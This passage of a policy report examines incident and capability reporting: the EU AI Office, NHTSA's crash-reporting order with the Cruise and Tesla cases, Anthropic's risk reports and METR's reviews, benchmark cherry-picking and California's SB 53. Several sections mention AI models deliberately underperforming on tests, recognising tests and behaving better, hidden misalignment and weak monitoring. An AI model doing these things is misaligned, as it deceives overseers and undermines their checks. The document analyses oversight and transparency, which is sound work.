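The new model might not be the cause, however. OpenAI might have made its detection software more sensitive, or more people who were already ill might have started using ChatGPT. A relative limit also misses a harm that is high but steady, so 500,000 cases a week could continue indefinitely without triggering a report. A fixed ceiling would solve this, but Gomez and colleagues do not propose a figure, and companies would have a strong interest in a high one. The researchers also acknowledge that reliable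 baselines would take sustained data collection, probably across several developers. Regulators cannot set a good limit without knowing these rates, so regular reports of them would be a sensible first step.

### Who sees the reports

Incident reports go to the AI Office, not to the public. Outsiders know that OpenAI reported one incident but not two others mainly because the Commission answered journalists' questions. They still cannot read the report or compare it with what OpenAI published.

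Independent experts see some of the information. The European Commission's 60-member scientific panel held a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The Commission notes that the panel's members have signed declarations of confidentiality.

Other developers have no guaranteed access to the lessons from reported incidents. GovAI found that the EU system requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of what companies learn. If the Hugging Face attack had been disclosed only in a confidential report to the AI Office, Anthropic could not have built its tests based on it. The Commission has said it wants its approach for high-risk systems to align with the OECD's common reporting framework. A shared format would make it easier to pool anonymised lessons, but someone would still have to publish them.

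## US crash reports for automated cars: a working mandate since 2021

Carmakers and robotaxi companies in the United States have had to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. This is one of the few incident-reporting mandates for AI systems with years of results. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, imposed it through *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). NHTSA already had the power to demand reports, so Congress did not have to pass a new law. The agency can also make companies recall defective vehicles.

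### Which crashes companies must report

The order covers two kinds of system. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road at all times. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's driverless taxis, does all the driving in at least some conditions.

Only companies that NHTSA names in the order have to report. They include carmakers, software developers and operators of driverless fleets, but not individual owners or drivers. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) put the original number at 108 companies, and there are now 106.

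NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, may require a crash on a public road to be reported if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A shorter window would miss crashes in which the system hands control back to the driver at the last moment. In 2022, NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, and found that Autopilot had stopped controlling the car, on average, less than a second before impact.

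The deadline depends on the type of system and the severity of the crash.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | 5 days |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
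| Only property damage, up to $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

The reporting period starts when the company receives notice of the crash. A news report, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has not verified the claim. NHTSA chose a broad and objective definition of a crash so that companies would have to make few judgement calls. It is much easier to tell whether an air bag went off than whether a model's deception increased catastrophic risk, which AI developers must judge under California's SB 53.

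A late, incomplete or false report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A company that filed 100 reports 50 days late could reach that maximum.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month under the companies' names, whereas California keeps AI incident reports confidential. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the public files include the car's make and model, the month, the type of road and a description of the crash. NHTSA removes personal details. Companies can ask it to withhold only three items as business secrets: the version of the automation system, whether the car was being used in the conditions it was designed for, and the crash description.

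Those three items can matter a great deal when working out why a crash happened. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model Y that left a Missouri highway. Tesla's filing confirmed that driver assistance was engaged, but the public version had redactions.

### Why the deadline went from one day to five

The original order gave companies one day to report any serious crash and ten days to send a fuller account. NHTSA (2021) defended the two steps as a way to learn of crashes promptly while giving companies time to collect details. By the end of that year, it had decided to relax the rule for less serious cases. Its *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) took effect in May 2023 and allowed five days for crashes that involved only an air bag deployment or a tow-away.

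Companies still objected to the one-day deadline for the worst crashes. They argued that it forced them to keep staff on call on weekends and holidays, made errors more likely and gave the agency no real benefit. NHTSA largely came to agree. It acknowledges in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that it often waited several days to follow up on a report, and that most companies contacted it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash anyway.

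The version that took effect in June 2025 therefore allows five days for all serious crashes. It also ended several other duties:

- reporting Level 2 crashes whose only serious result was a tow-away
- reporting some minor bumps, mostly those in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car
- filing a monthly report when there was nothing to report
- filing a second report on a crash that another company had already covered, unless it had different information

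The industry had a good case on these points, since empty monthly reports and duplicates gave NHTSA almost no information. It is harder to argue that the overall burden is excessive. NHTSA estimates that companies spend a total of 19,208 hours a year complying with the current order, down from 31,319. At the agency's average labour cost of $126.29 an hour, that comes to about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $22,000 per company. The estimate assumes an average of two hours per report. When some commenters questioned NHTSA's figures in 2026, the agency accepted that complex crashes take longer to report but kept the two-hour average.

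One of President Trump's transition teams had recommended abolishing the crash-reporting programme, according to a Reuters report cited in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025), by the consumer group Consumer Reports. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* found that the 2025 version kept the order's basic structure but significantly eased some duties. Consumer Reports complained that the new version did little about companies that failed to report crashes.

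NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) kept the order unchanged and rejected requests to add near misses, which the agency said would increase the burden. The current version expires in April 2028, and the agency plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. The order does not regulate how automated vehicles behave on the road, but the federal government is working on rules that would, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

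### Counting crashes without counting miles

Tesla looked far worse than its competitors in the first public figures. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) listed 392 Level 2 crashes reported by May 15, 2022, of which Tesla had reported 273 and Honda 90. A companion report listed 130 crashes of automated driving systems, including 62 from Waymo, 34 from the shuttle operator Transdev and 23 from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors.

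The number of reports has since grown considerably. NHTSA now expects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports a year, which it says is in line with what it has received under the 2025 rules. It expects about 5,400 for automated driving systems, even though far fewer cars have them, partly because companies must report many of those systems' minor crashes.

None of these totals shows which system is safest. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. They also differ in how many of their crashes they learn about. A car with a good data connection can alert its maker within minutes of an air bag deployment, but the maker of a less connected car may never hear of the crash unless the owner calls.

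Suppose two companies each run a fleet with the same kind of system.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 10 million | 2 million |
| Reportable crashes that happened | 40 | 20 |
| Share the company learns about | 100% | 40% |
| Reports filed | 40 | 8 |
| Reports per million miles | 4 | 4 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 4 | 10 |

Fleet B crashes two and a half times as often per mile as Fleet A, but its owner never discovers some of the crashes. Fleet A therefore has five times as many reported crashes as Fleet B in total, and the same number per mile. Dividing by miles corrects for the difference in size but not for the undiscovered crashes. Both companies could be obeying the order, because it does not require them to install better equipment to detect crashes.

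The type of driving also matters, because drivers often use Level 2 systems on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, while robotaxis have done most of their driving on city streets. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *NHTSA Standing General Order Crash Data* similarly argues, on carmakers' behalf, that the reports need context before they can be used to judge relative safety.

NHTSA agrees that the data cannot support such rankings, but in 2026 it refused to collect mileage. It described the order as an early-warning system for defects and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation. That is reasonable for the agency's own purposes, but it leaves buyers, insurers and city governments with published counts they cannot interpret. Robotaxi companies could easily supply monthly mileage because they already monitor their fleets closely, but this would be harder for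 a manufacturer that cannot tell remotely when drivers switch on its Level 2 system.

OpenAI's list of 19 agent incidents had the same gap. AI developers have less excuse for it than carmakers because their agents run on computers they control or can monitor.

### How researchers added Waymo's mileage

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, which has allowed researchers to calculate crash rates. The most detailed study, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025), is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers driving without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025.

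1. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from its reports to NHTSA and divided them by its driverless miles.
2. For comparison, they calculated human crash rates from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas, leaving out motorways.
3. They adjusted the human rates for where in each city Waymo drives, because some streets are more dangerous than others.
4. They also raised the human figures for injury crashes, because people do not report about a third of these crashes to the police.
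5. They compared the rates for 11 types of crash, such as collisions at junctions.

Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They also had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, but that figure is based on a handful of cases and is much less certain.

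The fourth step is open to dispute because the number of unreported human crashes is an estimate. However, the difference would still be large without the adjustment. For every 100 injury crashes human drivers have after the adjustment, they have about 68 before it, so a 92% reduction would become about 88%.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on reports to NHTSA. Researchers at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, where they would have expected 26 for human drivers. Waymo helped with this study too, but a company has less control over whether an injured person files a claim.

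The reporting order makes these results more credible, since anyone can compare Waymo's crash counts with the government's files, and Waymo could face a penalty for leaving crashes out. But disclosing mileage is voluntary, so a company with a poor crash rate can withhold its mileage and be mistaken for one that has driven too few miles to calculate a rate, as in Dye's model.

### Cruise's incomplete report

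On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise learned about the dragging within hours. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise later hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew before the company met regulators on October 3. Staff at those meetings tried to show a video of the whole crash but did not mention the dragging, and internet problems probably prevented some officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

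California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented what happened.

| Authority | Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Loss of its driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
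| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer supervision |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 fine, with prosecution deferred if Cruise met certain conditions |

In its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. Its settlement with NHTSA also required it to report how many vehicles it was running and how far they travelled, information the agency does not require from other companies.

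Two days after losing its California permits, Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars to correct the software that had made the taxi pull over, and its chief executive resigned. In December it dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. It returned to some cities in 2024 with human drivers behind the wheel. That December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion, and moved the work to driver assistance for private cars.

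Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million. In the earlier calculation of when a company is better off reporting, nearly all of the added loss from a failed concealment would come from losing permits and trust. That loss was so large because California could take Cruise's cars off the road. No US agency currently issues permits for training or testing frontier AI models, so an AI developer that left a similar fact out of a report would not face the same immediate loss.

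Officials learned of the dragging from a video, because the reports Cruise filed under the order omitted it. But the duty to report gave prosecutors a specific document that Cruise should have completed truthfully, whereas a company that leaves an embarrassing detail out of a voluntary blog post may have broken no law. The order should not be credited with ending Cruise's robotaxi service, because General Motors also cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

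### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting on August 19, 2025, according to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). Tesla had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes, when most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. NHTSA (2025) noted that many of the late reports had arrived in a single batch. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

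In October the agency sent Tesla a list of more than 100 potentially late reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) asks when Tesla first received notice of each crash, which employees knew about it and whether faulty equipment in the cars had failed to send data. It also asks why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. The press had linked that crash to Autopilot, while Tesla had blamed a drunk driver.

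Whether Tesla broke the rules could depend on when it had notice of the crashes. If its systems never passed on the data, Tesla may not have known about some crashes until months later, and the five-day reporting period would have started only then. If the data reached Tesla but nobody processed it, NHTSA could argue that the company already had notice, because the order counts information from any internal source. AI developers could face the same dispute over incidents recorded in logs that nobody has read.

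Tesla replied in November and asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its answers secret (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). The audit was still open in April 2026, according to *NHTSA Ends 15-Month Tesla Smart Summon Probe* (2026), a blog post by the car-parts seller TParts. Tesla has therefore had many months to correct its reporting without a penalty, and other companies still do not know how strictly NHTSA will treat such a failure.

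### What the reports changed

The mandate's clearest effect has been on NHTSA's investigations. The agency's older reporting system did not identify which cars had automated features, and it covered deaths only if somebody had made a claim or alleged a defect. The new reports let the agency look for patterns across crashes.

NHTSA identified four crashes of Teslas using Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system despite its name, in conditions such as sun glare and fog. In October 2024 it opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million cars. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine incidents, one of them fatal, and raises concerns that the system fails to detect when poor visibility impairs its cameras. In March 2026 the agency moved the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that often comes before a recall.

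The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023, and Tesla reported it seven months later, on June 27, 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility. Preparing the report may have drawn the company's attention to the problem, but engineers could also have discovered the crash and started work on the report and the update at the same time. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents.

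Crash reports also contributed to an investigation of Waymo cars that had hit gates, chains and similar objects. Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles in May 2025, after it had already updated their software. The reporting order mattered less for the software update than for the investigation, because Waymo had its own records of the collisions and good reasons to prevent more of them.

Other dangers never appeared in the reports because they didn't cause a crash. In 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. NHTSA opened an investigation after seeing a media report, and a school district in Austin supplied further cases. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December. Near-miss reporting might have revealed the pattern earlier, without relying on bystanders' footage.

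The order also led directly to the public data, which researchers have used to calculate Waymo's crash rates. Journalists have used it to look for deaths that companies did not publicise, as Lambert (2026) set out to do in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*.

Nobody has shown that the order made automated cars safer overall. The order applied to all the main companies at once, so there is no comparable group that did not have to report, nor is there a consistent record of crashes from before 2021. Better sensors and software could explain any improvement just as well. The trend in reports is also hard to interpret, since a drop in Level 2 reports after June 2025 might only mean that companies no longer had to report tow-aways.

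## Anthropic's risk report and other capability results published by choice

Crash reports describe harm that has already happened, but AI developers also test their models for dangerous abilities before anyone gets hurt. For most of the industry's history, they have decided for themselves which results to publish. In 2026 Anthropic went well beyond the usual system card by publishing long reports on the risk of catastrophe from its models. It also let METR, the evaluator that had investigated OpenAI's agents, compare the reports with evidence the public could not see.

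### How a system card arrives at a number

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4 that included a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards, so it released the model with filters to block help with such weapons.

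The ratio depends on the baseline. A third group used Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released on the same day, and scored 42%. The Opus 4 group scored only 1.5 times as high. The first ratio measures how much Opus 4 adds to a search engine, and the second measures how much more it helps than Sonnet 4. A developer that always compares its new model with the previous one can report a series of small increases while the total risk grows a great deal.

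The choice of test matters just as much, because writing a good plan falls short of building a weapon, and answering multiple-choice questions on virology falls even further short. Tests can also saturate, which means that models score so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer measure improvement. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability.

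Testers have to decide how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities, which specialists call elicitation. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on a set of visual puzzles with limited computing power and 88% with about 172 times as much. A model with a 5% chance of completing a task on each attempt will probably fail if tested once, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and an attacker may well be able to make that many.

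A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and judged this unlikely, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether anything could make the scores misleading.

Developers train several versions of a model and may test a different version from the one they sell. A version trained to refuse dangerous requests can score poorly on a test of weapons knowledge because it refuses to answer, even if it could answer correctly. Careful developers therefore also test a version without that training.

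Finally, the developer chooses what to leave out. Some omissions are justified, because a full account of a weapons-related capability test could help an attacker. But readers usually cannot tell whether a detail was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

### From a practice run to 186 pages

A system card normally accompanies the release of one model. In its risk reports, Anthropic covers its models together, including those it uses only internally, and argues for an overall conclusion about catastrophic harm. The reports began as practice for duties that Anthropic expected to face under its own safety framework. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk from models acting on their own at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic (2025) removed text that could help people misuse a model, or that was commercially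 sensitive and of too little public benefit. It showed METR the removed text and asked whether the removals were appropriate.

The next report, in February 2026, rated the risk from AI automating research as very low. METR assessed this conclusion in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported it. METR (2026) also published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

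Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), dated August 14, covers the period up to July 15. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic made eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe misalignment it has not noticed is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm. It also listed ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes and behaving better in them.

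Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". The February report had called the category "sabotage", so the two ratings may not cover exactly the same risks.

Some of the report was unflattering. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a gap that lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the filters, until April 2026. Anthropic also revealed "Model 2", an internal model that it had no plans to release and that people who read only system cards would not have known about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz credited the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

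### The same rating for a different reason

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

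A low risk rating based on good safeguards might last as models improve, but one based on the models' limited abilities will last only until the next few releases remove those limits.

METR had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic omitted from the public one. These examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, since describing how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. But anyone who relied on the public version would have overestimated the monitoring, and METR could correct this only in general terms.

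Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report also covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. AI that helps build better AI could leave less time to notice and fix problems, so Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was twice as fast.

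The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was moving 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

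A reader told only that the figure was below two might have guessed 1.5. At that speed, a year's work takes eight months, while at 1.97 it takes about six. Anthropic's statement could therefore be true and still lead readers to guess a figure well below the one the company believed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

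METR published a separate estimate of the acceleration on the same day. Its staff spent over eleven weeks on the estimate, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

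METR's own figure rests on choices like those behind a system card.

- The main benchmark analysis put progress at 1.9 times its previous pace, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4.
- Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, Brinsa adds, which could make the later increase look larger.

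Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at about 1.7 in an earlier system card, and that adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

Staff opinion was a poor substitute for these measurements. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In its 2025 experiment, 16 experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

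### More access, more redaction

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

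METR's terms have changed with each arrangement.

| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part | Nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal data, the private risk report and staff interviews | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
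| Embedded team, announced October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories set in advance | Not yet known |

Сизов (2026) gives the terms in the last row in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* and puts the team at six researchers. METR may also state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Permitted redactions include information about model architectures, so METR may still be unable to publish some of what it learns.

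Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's argument has some force, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing. But the argument doesn't apply to showing the evidence to a government. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full assessment and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

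On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. METR's assessment had come out five days earlier, which suggests but does not prove a connection.

### What Anthropic's openness shows about voluntary reporting

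Anthropic chose to give METR a level of access to internal research data that METR called unprecedented. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions. It had also promised to work with outside evaluators when it signed a White House accord with other companies. The reviews led to corrections, about monitoring and the pace of research, that SB 53's short incident reports would not have revealed. A legislature drafting a rule in 2025 would probably not have asked for the same evidence.

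Google, Meta and OpenAI have also cooperated. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside these companies and Anthropic.

However, METR needed the private version of the report, which Anthropic gave it, to show that the public version understated the acceleration. A company that showed nobody its private estimates could understate them in public without being detected, and would look more consistent than Anthropic. Voluntary review therefore exposes the faults of companies that agree to it, which gives other companies a reason to refuse.

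In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. In both of its autumn reviews, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which weakens the objection about closeness but not the one about access. Anthropic compares the embedded team to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. Anthropic also chose METR itself, whereas in the "trust but verify" approach that Ziosi describes in California, government bodies check what companies disclose.

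Voluntary review can also be slow. METR published its November review 113 days after the risk report's cutoff date for covering Anthropic's models. If progress had doubled in speed, the models would have improved as much in that time as they previously did in seven and a half months.

### Late cards and missing cards

Other developers have sometimes failed to publish even a basic safety document on time. All four releases came in 2025, before California's law took effect.

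| Product | Release | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2 | February 25, about three weeks later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | Mid-April, about three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | No system card |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20, six weeks later |

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need a system card. Google had labelled the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, although the public could already use it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise, made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, to be open about its safety testing. Google denied this. There was no penalty for breaking the promise.

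A card published six weeks late can still help researchers, but by then customers have chosen the model without it. The delays also show how easily a company can redefine a voluntary commitment, for example by deciding that a widely used model is only experimental or not at the frontier.

### Scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published that December, is the broadest measure of what developers disclose. Wan, Klyman and other academic researchers scored each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it reveals how much computing power it used. They found that the average score had fallen sharply.

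| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 14 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

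The fall happened partly because the 2025 edition had new questions and covered several companies for the first time. But some companies that appear in both editions also scored much lower, with Meta falling from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18.

The rise in 2024 is better evidence that outside pressure can change what companies publish. The researchers asked developers to submit their own answers, and each developer disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 questions on average. These disclosures account for a large part of the 21-point rise. The next edition suggests the improvement was fragile.

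A high score does not mean that a company's models are safe or that its answers are complete. A developer gets credit for publishing a test result even if it ran the test ten times and chose the best result.

### Publishing the best of 27

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 17 points apart, so some of the difference between versions was luck. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete in the ranking, but anyone can use a short calculation to check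 the effect of choosing the luckiest score.

Suppose a company tests n equally good versions, and each score equals the true score plus independent random noise that follows a bell curve. The probability that a single version scores less than x standard deviations above the true score is Φ(x), so the probability that all n do is Φ(x)ⁿ. For x = 1.5, Φ(x) is about 0.933, and 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. With ten versions, the best score therefore has about an even chance of exceeding the true score by more than 1.5 standard deviations.

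The table gives the average effect. The last two columns assume a 100-question test on which every version would get 50% in the long run, so each version's score has a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Versions tested | Average error of the best score, in standard deviations | Best score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 53% | 47% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 58% | 42% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 60% | 40% |
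| 100 | 2.51 | 63% | 37% |

In practice, versions of a model differ in quality, and a company ought to release its best one. Part of the top-scoring version's lead is therefore real, but its score is still likely to be too high. Retesting that version on fresh questions removes the bias. Chatbot Arena's operators replied that a model keeps collecting new votes after its release, which has the same effect.

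That works only if the company releases the version it tested. Meta announced that a version of Llama 4 Maverick had come second in the ranking, but it had tuned that version for conversation and released a different one to the public. The public version later ranked 32nd.

### When a low score is the welcome one

A developer wants a high score in a popularity contest, but it may prefer a low score on a test of help with biological weapons, because a high score could require expensive safeguards, delay a release or alarm a regulator. By the same arithmetic, a company that published only the lowest of ten scores would understate the danger by about 1.5 standard deviations.

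Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 45% on the 100-question test, and its model's true score is 50%. On a single test, the model has about a 16% chance of scoring below 45% and wrongly avoiding the safeguards. If the developer tests ten equally capable versions and reports only the lowest score, that chance rises to about 82%.

A developer can get a similar result, without discarding any scores, by putting little effort into testing. It can give the model one attempt instead of 50, withhold useful tools or try only one set of instructions. This can happen unintentionally, because testers have less reason to keep looking after a reassuring result than after an alarming one. The same system card could therefore overstate a model's coding skill, measured with the best available settings, and understate its dangerous abilities, measured with the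 default ones.

Anthropic's estimate of its research speed was wrong in the direction this would predict, because "less than two" was the more reassuring description. This is only one case, and Anthropic did privately think its central estimate was probably too high.

Developers could make selective reporting much harder by deciding before a test which model version they will report and how many attempts it will get, and by publishing how many versions and settings they tried. For dangerous abilities, they should also report their highest score under any setting, because an attacker needs only one method that works.

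## Capability results published by law: California's transparency reports and the EU model report

Developers that published system cards late or not at all in 2025 faced no penalty. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk tests with each new frontier model. The EU's rules require more testing than California's, but the full results go to a regulator.

A law can require a developer to publish the results of its own tests, to run tests that the law specifies, or to let an outside body test the model and publish what it finds. A developer that only has to publish can choose easy tests. If it has to run specified tests, it can't do that, but the public may never see the results. If an outside body tests the model and publishes the findings, the developer doesn't control the test or the report.

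### What SB 53 requires

Under the text that AGORA reproduces, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps they took to follow their safety framework. A system card that contains all this counts as a transparency report.

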